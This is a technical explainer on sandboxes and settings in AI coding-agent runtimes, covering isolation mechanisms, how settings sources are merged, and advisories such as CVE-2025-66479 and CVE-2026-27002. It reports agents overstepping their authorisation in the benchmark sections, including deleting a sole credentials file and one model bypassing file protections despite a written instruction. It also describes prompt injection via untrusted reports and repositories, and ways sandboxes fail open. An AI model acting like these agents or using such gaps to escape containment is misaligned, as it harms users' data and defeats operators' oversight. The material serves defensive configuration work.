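# Sandbox escape and configuration weaknesses in AI agent runtimes

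## Agent runtimes, sandboxes and the settings that define them

An agent runtime is a program that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions, or tool calls, that the model requests. Runtimes for software work include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is finished. Unless further restrictions are in place, those commands run with the developer's own permissions, so they can usually access every document in the account, every key file the account can read, and the internet.

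A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, networks, processes and credentials that an agent's actions can touch. The machine and user account outside it are the host. The sandbox policy is the set of rules that the sandbox must enforce. The operator, meaning whoever sets up the runtime, writes most of these rules in settings files. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, presents the sandbox as both a protection and a remedy for approval fatigue, because the user no longer has to confirm every low-risk command. But nobody reviews the commands that stay within the sandbox's limits, so there is no human check if the policy is wrong.

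### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool (the shell) and an argument (`npm test`). The request is only text, and nothing on the machine changes until the runtime acts on it.

The runtime first checks the request against its permission rules. A rule can deny a call, make the runtime ask the user, or allow the call. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to the annotated settings in *Secure agent setup*, the manual for Apache Magpie, a framework that open-source maintainers use to run coding agents. The runtime bases its decision on the text of the command and, in one mode, on a second model's judgement of whether the command looks safe. But the text may not show what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project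 has registered under that name.

If the call is allowed, the runtime starts the command as a new process and attaches the sandbox to it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then enforces the sandbox's limits. When the process tries to write to a file, the kernel permits or refuses the write regardless of the command's name or why the model issued it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also apply to every script or program the command starts.

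On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox gives a command a private network with no outside connection, and on macOS the operating system blocks direct connections. The command can reach outside servers only through a proxy, which runs on the host and checks the name of each requested server against a list. The kernel therefore blocks direct connections, but an ordinary program controls which servers the command may reach.

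The command's output returns to the model as text, and the loop starts again. If the sandbox blocked something, the output includes the failure, and the model may try to rerun the same command without the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user is then prompted to approve the retry, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs without a prompt. A rule that allows a command also approves its unsandboxed retry, so an operator who adds one to avoid a prompt may also let the command run outside the sandbox. A setting turns off these retries.

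A good deal never enters the sandbox at all. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules inside the runtime, so a setting that hides a file from sandboxed commands does not stop the Read tool from opening it. Three other things run with the user's full access:

- hooks, which are commands that the runtime runs automatically at set events, such as the start of a session;
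- local MCP servers, helper programs that offer the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol;
- commands that the operator has excluded from the sandbox by name.

OpenAI describes the Codex sandbox as covering both the built-in file operations and the commands that Codex starts. Claude Code's sandbox has a different boundary, so an operator who switches between the two products changes what is sandboxed. To contain all of Claude Code within one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox package.

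### Four kinds of isolation

On a developer's own machine, both products confine commands by attaching operating-system rules to a process. macOS has a built-in framework, Seatbelt, that applies a profile of permitted operations to a program. On Linux, a runtime combines several tools. Bubblewrap starts a command in fresh namespaces, private views of system resources, so the command finds only the folders the runtime has placed there. Landlock removes access to parts of the file system from a process and its descendants. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and can block those that open network connections. The combination changes between versions. Willison found Landlock and seccomp in Codex in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), but by June 2026 OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed bubblewrap and seccomp as the Linux default.

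A container gives a group of processes its own file system, process list and network, but the processes still use the host's kernel. A host folder appears inside only if the operator mounts it. The whole runtime can run inside the container, which then restricts hooks, file tools and MCP servers as well as shell commands. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that much of the open-source agent ecosystem and of local developer tooling relies on standard Docker containers.

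A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel, which is why Anthropic ranks it as the strongest separation among its options. Firecracker is a lightweight virtual machine, or microVM. gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. Marchand and colleagues note that large providers typically use either Firecracker or gVisor. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines. A proxy outside the machine holds the user's GitHub token, so the agent works with a narrower credential.

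Some runtimes execute model-written code inside their own process, using an interpreter for a language such as JavaScript or Python that exposes only chosen functions. For example, a script might be able to look up a customer record but not open a file. This approach starts quickly and needs no help from the operating system. However, the script runs in the same process as the runtime, so the operating system gives it the same permissions. If the script reaches a function that the interpreter should have withheld, there is no second barrier unless the operator has also sandboxed the runtime.

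### What a sandbox policy contains

The same components recur across products, though their names differ and the settings are often spread over several files. The table lists the components with an invented example, the *shop policy*. A developer wants an agent to edit the code of an online shop and run its tests. The code is in `~/shop`, which is the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is meant to work.

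| Component | What it decides | Value in the shop policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The general level of access | Write in the workspace |
| Writable roots | Folders below which the sandbox permits writing | `~/shop` and a temporary folder, except `~/shop/.git` and the runtime's own settings folder |
| Readable files | What commands may read | System folders, the temporary folder and `~/shop`; nothing else in the home folder |
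| Mounts | Host folders that appear in a container or virtual machine | `~/shop` only, if the developer uses one |
| Network rules | Servers that commands may contact | An allowlist (all else refused) with one entry, `registry.npmjs.org` |
| Available tools | What the model can request | Shell and file editing; no web tools, no MCP servers |
| Credentials | Secrets within reach | `GITHUB_TOKEN` removed from the commands' environment |
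| Approvals | When the runtime must ask | Before any command runs outside the sandbox |
| Failure | What happens if the sandbox cannot start | The runtime refuses to run (it fails closed) |

The sandbox mode is shorthand for several other configuration lines. Codex has three modes: `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`, the last of which removes the file and network limits altogether. Approvals are set separately, and OpenAI lets users combine a policy of never asking with any mode. Switching off the prompts removes the person who might have refused a request to leave the sandbox, but does not by itself widen the sandbox.

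By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, although they can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder. Anthropic ships no built-in list of credentials to protect. The line for readable files is easy to leave out because a reader may assume that a sandbox hides private files. Apache Magpie's policy restricts reading by blocking the entire home folder and then allowing particular paths. File rules don't protect secrets in environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, so the same policy also removes ten of these variables by name.

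Real policies are much longer than nine lines. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, needs the system's password store, which the sandbox blocks, so Apache Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox. To keep some control over it, the project lists more than a hundred patterns for `gh` commands that need the user's approval, and these make up most of the policy's approval rules.

The last line of the table differs from a common default. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if a required component is missing, the runtime fails open, continuing without the sandbox unless the operator has set it to stop.

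### Where unwanted actions come from

An attacker on an ordinary computer first has to get code to run. In an agent runtime, as Marchand and colleagues point out, the operator has granted code execution by design. The remaining question is how that ability comes to be used for a purpose the operator didn't choose.

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as an instruction. Magpie's maintainers face this risk because their agents read vulnerability reports from strangers on machines that also hold cloud credentials, signing keys and details of unpublished vulnerabilities. A report could contain a hidden instruction to disclose any of these. Anthropic gives this risk as the reason to limit file and network access together. An agent with open network access can send out the keys it reads, and an agent with unrestricted file access can undo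 the network limit. A sandbox does not make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it can block the resulting action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues that a successful injection then achieves little.

A malicious repository can carry such text too, but it also has a second route that does not depend on the model. Runtimes load settings and hooks from the project folder, so when a developer opens a stranger's project, the runtime loads the stranger's settings and hooks. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder, but two vulnerabilities let a project take effect before they had done so. CVE-2025-59536 (CVSS severity score 8.8 out of 10) could let the project's code run, and was fixed in version 1.0.111. CVE-2026-21852 (7.5) could send out data, including Anthropic API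 keys, while the project loaded, and was fixed in version 2.0.65.

The remaining source is the model itself, which may do more than its task requires even without an attacker, for instance by deleting files that it takes for rubbish. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs from Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands with six models. It counts an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and the action either changed something or read a location that the scenario marks as sensitive. In one scenario, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was asked to tidy a folder of five files and deleted them all, including two that were rubbish and one that was the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

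The paper's best-known figure comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the agent was authorised to do and one without it. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of the scenarios with that paragraph and in 17.1% without it. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

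These gaps are probably larger than an operator would generally see. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also vary, the effect for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Repeating the MiniMax test with a different random seed gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A written statement of scope therefore seems to help, but how much is not yet known.

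The difference between runtimes looks more robust. In the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also had the highest task completion rate (74.8%), so inactivity does not explain its lower rate of overstepping, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The absolute rates have two limitations. The agents ran with the permission gate disabled, which resembles unattended work more than supervised work. When a person re-read a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the automatic verdicts of overreach were wrong, all in one category of scenario.

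The problem persists in newer models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used three 2026 models to continue real coding sessions. They found little overreach in the average session, but each model had its own weakness. When a written instruction in the project forbade bypassing file protections, two of the models stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 continued. A sandbox is therefore still needed for cases in which a model does not follow instructions.

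### Escapes, weaknesses and permitted actions

A sandbox escape is any effect outside the sandbox that its policy was meant to prevent, whatever caused it. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, for example, a model counted as escaping a container if it read a certain file on the host, whether a kernel bug or a careless setting had let it through. But as the shop policy shows, the cause matters a great deal to anyone who has to repair the damage.

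Suppose first that a command changes a file in the developer's home folder, although the policy permits writing only in `~/shop` and the temporary folder. The policy was right, but the sandbox failed to enforce it, perhaps because it checked a path without checking whether it was a link to somewhere else. Only the vendor can fix such a flaw, normally with an update and a public advisory.

Suppose a build fails, and the developer gets it working by adding the whole home folder as a writable root. An agent can then edit the script that the user's shell runs at every start, and the host will later run the edited script outside the sandbox. This is a configuration weakness, meaning a setting, default or combination of settings that permits more than the operator intended. The sandbox is working as configured, and no update will remove the weakness from the developer's settings. Whether a default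 counts as a weakness depends on what the operator intended. Claude Code's wide read access, for example, is documented, and it is a weakness only for operators who believed the agent could not read their keys.

Lastly, the agent deletes an old backup inside `~/shop`. The policy allows deletion there, so the agent has not crossed a boundary. *SNARE* (2026), which extends the work of Qu and colleagues, describes a similar case in which an agent inside a sandbox opened a secrets file that its task did not require and copied the address of a live database into a new script. Even a perfect sandbox would have allowed the actions in both cases. To guard against them, an operator needs a narrower policy, a confirmation prompt before deletion, or a copy of the file stored elsewhere.

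Public counts of vulnerabilities reflect only part of this. When the hacking contest Pwn2Own opened a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026, its rules excluded exploits that needed a mode without permission checks, as well as model outputs that crossed no security boundary. Participants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. But such rules reward finding flaws in enforcement, so the results give little information about badly chosen settings. Research has a similar gap. Every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's survey relies on the policy's author being honest, and none deals with the author's mistakes.

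## How settings from several sources are combined

The lines of the shop policy would rarely all come from one file. The developer keeps personal settings in the home folder, the team commits settings to the repository, and an employer may install a file that applies to every machine it owns. The runtime also has built-in defaults, accepts command-line options and, in some products, keeps a separate entry for each agent. It combines all these sources into the effective policy, which is the policy in force.

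The runtime ignores any source it isn't allowed to load and any key (a named setting) that a source isn't allowed to set, then combines the rest key by key. An order of precedence determines which source wins when two set the same key, and a merge rule determines whether the winning value replaces the other or is combined with it. Operators need to know both the order and the merge rule. In Claude Code, for example, a higher-ranking file overrides a lower one when the value is a single switch, but can usually only add to the lower file's value when it is a list.

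### Orders of precedence

Anthropic ranks five levels of settings for Claude Code, above the built-in defaults. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives the order for Codex.

| Rank | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings from the organisation | Command-line options |
| 2 | Settings passed on the command line | Project files, with the one closest to the current folder first |
| 3 | The user's own file for this project | A profile, which is a named set of user settings |
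| 4 | The file committed to the project | The user's general file |
| 5 | The user's general file | A file for the whole machine |
| 6 | Built-in defaults | Built-in defaults |

In both products, a project's settings override the user's general ones. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, this is because more specific scopes take precedence. That works well for most settings, since the people who maintain a project usually know better than a newcomer which model or test command suits it. But a more specific source is not necessarily trustworthy, because the repository may come from a stranger.

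Codex has further files for administrators, and their names are easy to confuse. On a Unix system, three of them can sit in the same folder, `/etc/codex`. The first, `config.toml`, ranks just above the built-in defaults, so almost any other source can override a restriction written there. The second, `managed_config.toml`, overrides even command-line options when Codex starts, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Users can still change most of its values during a session, but Codex treats its approval policy and sandbox mode as fixed. The third, `requirements.toml`, limits the values that every other source can set. If a user's file sets a forbidden sandbox mode, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the user.

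OpenClaw, a runtime for assistants that people can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp, also allows sandbox settings for individual agents. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, these settings override the global defaults, including the mode. Setting an agent's mode to `off` therefore removes its sandbox, even if the default is to sandbox every agent.

The sources can also vary with where a session runs. A Claude Code cloud session starts from a fresh copy of the repository, so it doesn't read the settings in the user's home folder or a managed settings file installed on the user's laptop. Managed settings delivered from Anthropic's servers do apply. If the user banned certain commands in the home folder settings, that ban doesn't carry over to the cloud.

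The same line can mean different things in different files. In Anthropic's sandbox settings, "." means the project folder in the project's file but `~/.claude` in the user's general file. A developer might block the home folder in the project's file and re-allow "." so that commands can still read the project. If the developer moves those two lines to the general file, commands can no longer read the project. Claude Code's `/status` command lists the loaded settings files, but not which file supplied each value. To see the combined sandbox settings, the user has to open the sandbox panel.

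### Replacement, union and intersection

Suppose the user's allowlist contains `registry.npmjs.org`, `github.com` and `pypi.org`. The project's allowlist contains `registry.npmjs.org` and `cdn.example.com`, and the project ranks higher. The merge rule decides which servers a command can reach:

| Merge rule | What it keeps | Effective allowlist | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Every entry on either list | `registry.npmjs.org`, `github.com`, `pypi.org`, `cdn.example.com` | 4 |
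| Replacement | Only the higher-ranking list | `registry.npmjs.org`, `cdn.example.com` | 2 |
| Intersection | Entries that are on both lists | `registry.npmjs.org` | 1 |

Union widens access because the project has added a server the user never allowed. Replacement also widens access, since one of the two servers on the resulting list is new, but this is harder to notice because the list has shrunk from three servers to two. Only intersection guarantees that the project cannot reach a server the user left out.

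Denylists need the opposite rule, because each entry on a denylist removes access. If the user blocks one server and the project blocks another, a union blocks both, while an intersection blocks neither. The safe combination of the two kinds of list is therefore

permitted = (A₁ ∩ A₂) − (D₁ ∪ D₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two allowlists and D₁ and D₂ the two denylists. This assumes that both sources have set an allowlist. How a runtime treats an empty or missing list is part of checking the configuration.

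Single values can't be merged this way, but a runtime can use the strictest one regardless of its source's rank. Claude Code does this with a cap on the model's reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the lowest cap applies if several files set one, so no file can raise a cap that another has set.

Claude Code combines most lists by taking the union of their entries across settings files. This is safe for its credential rules, because any settings file can add a ban on reading a file and none can remove one. Union is less safe for allowlists, and it can weaken a denylist if a second list makes exceptions to the first. Claude Code has one list of paths that commands may not read and another of exceptions that they may read. Where the two overlap, the narrower path takes precedence. A project therefore cannot remove the user's ban on reading the home folder, but it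 can allow commands to read a folder inside it unless a separate lock prevents this.

OpenClaw combines tool settings by intersection. Tools pass through up to eight filters, from a general profile to limits for subagents, and a later filter cannot restore a tool that an earlier one denied. The two exceptions are that a profile set for one agent replaces the general profile, and an agent's own list of tools for sandboxed work replaces the global one. An agent with a broader profile can therefore start with tools that the general profile left out, although the global allow and deny lists still apply.

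According to its documentation, the command-line version of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, replaces a user's allowlist with the organisation's but adds the organisation's denylist to the user's. This prevents users from getting around the organisation's rules, but a user who had allowed only two servers can now reach every server on the organisation's allowlist. Taking the intersection of the two allowlists would also have kept the user's stricter choice.

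### What a less trusted source may change

These cases suggest that, for any setting, a less trusted source should only be able to narrow the policy. Adding that source must never permit an action that the runtime would otherwise block. A runtime can meet this condition by intersecting allowlists, taking the union of denylists, choosing the stricter value for single-valued settings, or ignoring the less trusted source.

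On a company computer, the organisation is normally the most trusted source of settings, followed by the user and then the project. On a private computer, the user is the most trusted and the project is still the least. Yet in both Claude Code and Codex, project settings override those in the user's general file. This mismatch between trust and precedence causes most of the problems.

By default, Claude Code does not meet the condition for projects. For example, a repository's file can add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. A similar problem arose when a project's setting replaced the user's. Before version 2.1.285, a project could permit unsandboxed retries even if the user had forbidden them in the general settings file, but it can no longer do this. Since version 2.1.257, a project can no longer select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and only the user or the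 organisation can switch off the sandbox's file limits. Anthropic has been fixing the problem one key at a time, so operators have to look up how each key behaves.

Version 2.1.285 also added a more general fix. If an administrator forbids unsandboxed retries in managed settings, the sandbox becomes what Anthropic calls admin-required. Claude Code then still applies a repository's entries that deny access, but ignores those that would widen it. This nearly meets the condition stated above, though a repository's settings can still control whether sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

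The remedy can extend a server's approval from one project to all of the user's projects. Normally, when a user permanently approves a new server, Claude Code stores the approval in the user's own file for that project. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores entries that loosen restrictions in that file too, so it stores the approval in the user's general settings, which apply to every project.

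According to its documented order of precedence, Codex does not meet the condition between project and user either. A trusted project's file overrides the user's, and both can set the sandbox mode. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists several kinds of key that a project cannot override, such as those for login and telemetry, but the sandbox mode is not among them. A user whose file sets `read-only` may therefore get `workspace-write` in a project whose file sets it.

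Codex is better at combining user and organisation settings. Its requirements apply to values from any source. The organisation's command rules can only forbid a command or require a prompt, and if they conflict with a user's rules, the strictest decision wins. In Claude Code, an organisation can lock the lists of permitted servers and readable paths, but not the lists of extra writable folders and commands that run outside the sandbox, so developers can extend those two in their own settings. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, in an earlier edition, advised administrators to keep the managed list of excluded commands narrow, but developers can still exclude more commands themselves.

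Some programs, such as code editors, embed Claude Code and pass it their own settings. According to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a list of managed keys from the vendor PromptArmor, Claude Code drops these settings by default if an administrator has deployed a policy. The administrator can merge them instead, in which case Claude Code filters them so that they can tighten the policy but not loosen it.

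OpenClaw's tool lists mostly meet the condition, but its sandbox settings do not. The same operator normally writes both the global defaults and the entries for each agent, so neither source is less trusted than the other, which makes the sandbox settings' failure less serious. A more likely problem is that someone who reads that the default mode sandboxes every agent may miss the one entry that switches the sandbox off.

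### When project settings take effect

Claude Code and Codex both hold back at least some of a project's settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder. If the user marks a project as untrusted, Codex skips the project's configuration, hooks and command rules as a block, but still loads those of the user and the machine. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* confirms that the user's own hooks load whether or not the project is trusted.

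Claude Code divides a project's settings according to their effect. It immediately applies rules that deny a command or require a prompt, but delays additional working folders, plugin sources, most environment variables and rules that allow a command. This fits the narrowing condition, since a stranger's restrictions cannot give an agent more access. Codex's rule is simpler to understand, but it also discards any useful restrictions in the project.

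The file `.claude/settings.local.json` holds the user's own settings for a project. Claude Code applies the file's allow rules without waiting for trust, because the user's own approvals are saved there. A hostile repository could exploit this by including a file with the same name, so if Git tracks the file, Claude Code waits for trust before applying those rules, as it does with the committed file.

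All of this depends on the runtime doing nothing risky with a project's content before the user answers the trust prompt. In both of the Claude Code vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, this condition failed. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the public register's entry for CVE-2025-59536, attributes the flaw to a bug in the trust prompt. Starting Claude Code in an untrusted folder was enough to run the project's code. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* links the flaw to the project's configuration for MCP servers. The flaw affected all versions before 1.0.111, which fixed it.

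A project setting can change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Code read this setting and sent requests to the address before showing the trust prompt. Those requests could include the user's API key. The shell sandbox would not have blocked them, because the runtime itself sent them. Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw, which affected earlier versions.

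Codex has a stronger defence against this kind of redirection: it ignores the model provider's address in a project's file even after the user has trusted the project. That seems right, because a developer who trusts a project enough to run its tests has probably not considered whether it should also control where the API key is sent.

Published severity scores for the second flaw differ. ThaiCERT gives it 5.3 (medium), while the score quoted earlier is 7.5 (high). The scores for the first flaw are nearly the same, at 8.7 and 8.8.

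Loading the settings file later is not enough if another program reads the project first. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes an earlier case involving Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. A project can contain Yarn plugins, and on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, Claude Code could run code from those plugins before the user accepted the prompt. Claude Code 1.0.39 fixed this. To prevent such cases, a vendor has to find every helper program that the runtime starts before the user accepts the prompt and work out which project files each one loads.

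The prompt also has to make clear what the user is agreeing to. Claude Code used to ask, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reports that this warning did not properly explain that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. The vendor has since reworded it. The user still gives one answer for the whole folder, often before reading any of it, and the contents can change later. Claude Code reloads most edited settings during a session, including permissions and hooks. A later section covers edits made by the agent.

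### Why projects and agents override settings at all

Agents that do different work need different access. OpenClaw's documentation gives the example of one person running two agents. The first is a personal assistant that runs on the host with every tool. The second answers a family's WhatsApp group from inside a container, and can only read files and send messages in the current conversation. If the two shared a policy, one loose enough for the assistant to be useful would also let anyone in the group ask for actions on the owner's computer.

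Overrides can also make each project's policy narrower than any common policy that works for all projects. Suppose a developer has ten projects, each of which needs one server that the others do not. A single allowlist must contain all ten servers, so every project can reach nine that it doesn't need.

This is a good argument for letting projects choose, but an organisation can still limit the options. With Codex's requirements, for example, an administrator might permit only the modes `read-only` and `workspace-write`, and a project then picks whichever it needs. The limit can also vary by machine, so that commands can write files on build servers but not on laptops, for instance. However, OpenAI warns that Codex selects this policy by host name, which does not prove a machine's identity.

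Claude Code's lock on servers is less flexible. When it is on, only the allowlist in managed settings applies, so a project cannot use its own allowlist to limit itself to the servers it needs. To narrow access further, someone has to deny the unwanted servers by name. For organisations whose projects vary a lot, this brings back part of the problem of the ten servers.

Managed settings also help only if they reach the machine and do what the administrator expects. Codex can fetch its requirements from OpenAI's servers and keep a signed copy. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, it runs without those requirements. An administrator who needs the limits to hold even then should also install a requirements file on the machine, which Codex reads separately.

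Administrators can also make mistakes with user groups. Suppose one group's rule limits the sandbox to `read-only`, and another's requires approval on request. For an employee in both groups, Codex applies only the first matching rule and does not add the approval requirement from the second. An administrator who expected the two rules to combine would have left approvals unrestricted for that employee.

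A developer without an administrator can get some of the same protection. In Claude Code, forbidding unsandboxed retries through the `--settings` option also makes the sandbox admin-required, so repositories can no longer loosen it. The developer has to pass the option each time they start Claude Code, because setting the same value in the general settings file blocks the retries but leaves a project's other sandbox settings in force.

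## How sandbox configuration is checked

A policy takes effect only after the runtime has read it correctly and turned it into rules that the operating system can enforce. The runtime first parses each settings file and checks the names and types of the keys, then interprets the values. Some runtimes also refuse combinations of settings that their developers know to be dangerous. The earlier checks can run on one file at a time, but this one needs the effective policy, because two files that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. Once the runtime has translated the policy into operating-system rules, someone can test the running sandbox.

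Some invented mistakes in the shop policy show how far each kind of error can travel:

| Mistake in the shop policy | Earliest step that can catch it |
|---|---|
| A missing comma between two entries | Parsing |
| `"yes"` where the sandbox switch needs `true` | Checking types |
| `allowWrites` instead of `allowWrite` | Checking for unknown keys |
| A server entry that no address can ever match | Interpreting values |
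| A container with access to the whole host network | Refusing dangerous combinations |
| A path that means one folder to the developer and another to the sandbox | Inspecting the generated rules, or testing |
| `~/shop-old` instead of `~/shop`, when both folders exist | Review by someone who knows which folder the developer meant |

### Syntax, types and unknown keys

A parser detects syntax errors such as a missing comma or an unclosed bracket. Skipping a file that fails to parse is dangerous because the runtime then applies none of its restrictions. Parsers miss mistakes that leave the syntax valid. For example, most JSON parsers accept two entries with the same name and keep only the last, so a second `denyRead` list near the bottom of a file can replace the first without any message.

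Invalid JSON in a project's local settings file can also stop a change from taking effect. Anthropic documents that the `/sandbox` panel cannot save the user's choice in this case. Claude Code prints a warning, but a user who misses it may think the sandbox is now on.

Runtimes usually check the names and types of settings against a schema, a formal description of the keys a configuration file may contain. This check catches `"false"` in quotation marks where the runtime expects the plain value `false`. Missing this error could be serious, because JavaScript treats any non-empty text as true, so `"false"` could enable a setting it was meant to disable.

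Unknown keys are harder to handle. Ignoring them means a misspelt restriction has no effect, while rejecting them means an older version of the runtime can't load a file that uses a newer setting. Claude Code's `strictAllowlist`, which blocks unlisted servers without asking the user, needs version 2.1.219 or later. On a team with mixed versions, an older runtime that ignored this key would ask the user about unlisted servers instead of blocking them, and nothing in the file would show the difference. For keys that restrict access, it seems better to reject the file or at least show a visible warning.

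A schema that checks only names and types will accept a correct key in the wrong place. For example, it will accept `strictAllowlist` in a repository's settings, where the key has no effect.

Sometimes two programs share the checking. Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through Anthropic's open-source package sandbox-runtime, checks only its own settings, such as whether the path to the package is empty, and leaves the sandbox policy to the package. This division is sensible, but operators can't infer anything about the policy from a clean result in Crabbox.

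### An empty list that opened the network

CVE-2025-66479 is a flaw in how sandbox-runtime, a package that Claude Code's sandbox uses, interpreted a value with the correct syntax and type. The package's `allowedDomains` setting lists the servers that a command may contact, and the documentation said that an empty list would block all network access. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* explains that versions before 0.0.16 instead disabled the network sandbox when the list was empty, so commands could connect to any server.

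The package checked whether the list of allowed servers had any entries, and used the result to decide both whether it needed a proxy and whether to restrict the network. An empty list correctly meant that no proxy was needed, but it also left the network unrestricted. The package replaced a missing list with an empty one before the check, so it treated an operator who had left the network out of the policy the same as one who had forbidden all traffic.

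| Network setting | Intended effect | Before version 0.0.16 | In version 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No network limit | No network limit | No network limit |
| Empty list | All traffic blocked | No network limit | All traffic blocked |
| List with `registry.npmjs.org` | That server only | That server only | That server only |

With the fix, the package restricts the network whenever the policy contains network settings, even if the list is empty. It starts the proxy only if the list has an entry.

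INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. That score understates the problem for affected operators, because choosing the strictest possible setting left them with no limit at all. The intended limit still applied for operators who had allowed one server.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code with an update on 26 November 2025. The advisory followed on 4 December. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists it under the package's name, so an operator who searched only for Claude Code advisories could have missed it.

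In current versions of Claude Code, an empty list of allowed servers still does not by itself block all traffic from sandboxed commands. When a command needs a new server, Claude Code prompts the user in manual mode and allows the connection in the mode that bypasses permissions. To block all traffic, the operator must also turn on `strictAllowlist` and remove any rules that allow the WebFetch tool to contact particular servers, because Claude Code adds those servers to the sandbox's list. Anthropic documents this behaviour, so it is not a vulnerability, but an operator who expects an empty list to cut off an unattended agent would be just as exposed as if it were.

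If a product names its network presets, a reviewer can tell from the name what the operator wanted. Docker's *Policies* describes a preset called Locked Down, which blocks all outgoing traffic, including traffic to the model provider. Another, Balanced, blocks traffic by default but allows a basic set of servers for software work.

Open access should also have an explicit setting. In May 2026, the contributor dileepyavan (2026) proposed one for sandbox-runtime in *Allow network access while file system isolation is enabled*. It was meant for developers who need an unrestricted network but still want limits on files, and who would then not have to leave out a list to get both.

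### Other values that can fail open

A network address in the configuration can be ambiguous. For example, the IPv6 entry `::1:443` could be one address, or the address `::1` followed by port 443. On a denylist, Claude Code blocks every interpretation it can find. On an allowlist, it uses the address-and-port interpretation if that one is clear, and may otherwise drop the entry. Both rules err towards blocking, but if Claude Code can't find any interpretation of a denylist entry, it blocks nothing for that entry. The command `claude doctor`, which checks an installation for problems, warns about unreliable spellings.

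Claude Code's credential protection has a similar exception. It can give a command a placeholder instead of a secret and insert the real value only in requests to approved servers. For a secret in a file, the operator can supply a pattern that marks the part to hide. If the file is too large to mask or does not contain ordinary text, Claude Code fails closed by hiding all of it. On Linux, however, it leaves the file readable by default if the pattern matches nothing. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be missing, and recommends the stricter `deny` option if the pattern might miss a secret. Schema validation cannot check whether a valid pattern fits a particular file, so the operator has to test it on the real one.

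### Dangerous combinations

Other settings are unambiguous but still unsafe. OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a Docker container, and the operator can pass extra options to Docker. OSV's *CVE-2026-27002*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that versions before 2026.2.15 could apply options that undid the container's isolation. An attacker who inserted such options into the configuration could escape the container or reach data on the host. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7.

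Version 2026.2.15 blocks three kinds of option:

- dangerous mounts, of which the advisory names system folders and the Docker socket, the control interface for managing containers;
- the network mode `host`, in which the container shares the host's own network;
- the value `unconfined` for seccomp or AppArmor, a Linux mechanism that limits what particular programs may do.

OpenClaw checks the network mode and the two profiles when it validates the configuration. It also enforces the restrictions when it builds the command that creates the container, so the second check can still catch an unsafe option that bypassed the first. For operators who could not update immediately, Miggo's *CVE-2026-27002* repeats the project's advice to avoid such mounts and profiles and to use only the `none` (default) or `bridge` network mode.

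GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) reports that the new check in version 2026.2.23 refused the `host` mode but still accepted a mode in which one container joins another's network. An agent's sandbox could then reach services inside that network. Operators who followed the earlier advice to use only `none` or `bridge` were not exposed, and the advisory links to the later code changes. The check used a denylist, which fails when someone forgets a value, as denylists of commands do. An allowlist with only `none` and `bridge` would have refused the second mode, but it would also have refused any custom network that an operator needs.

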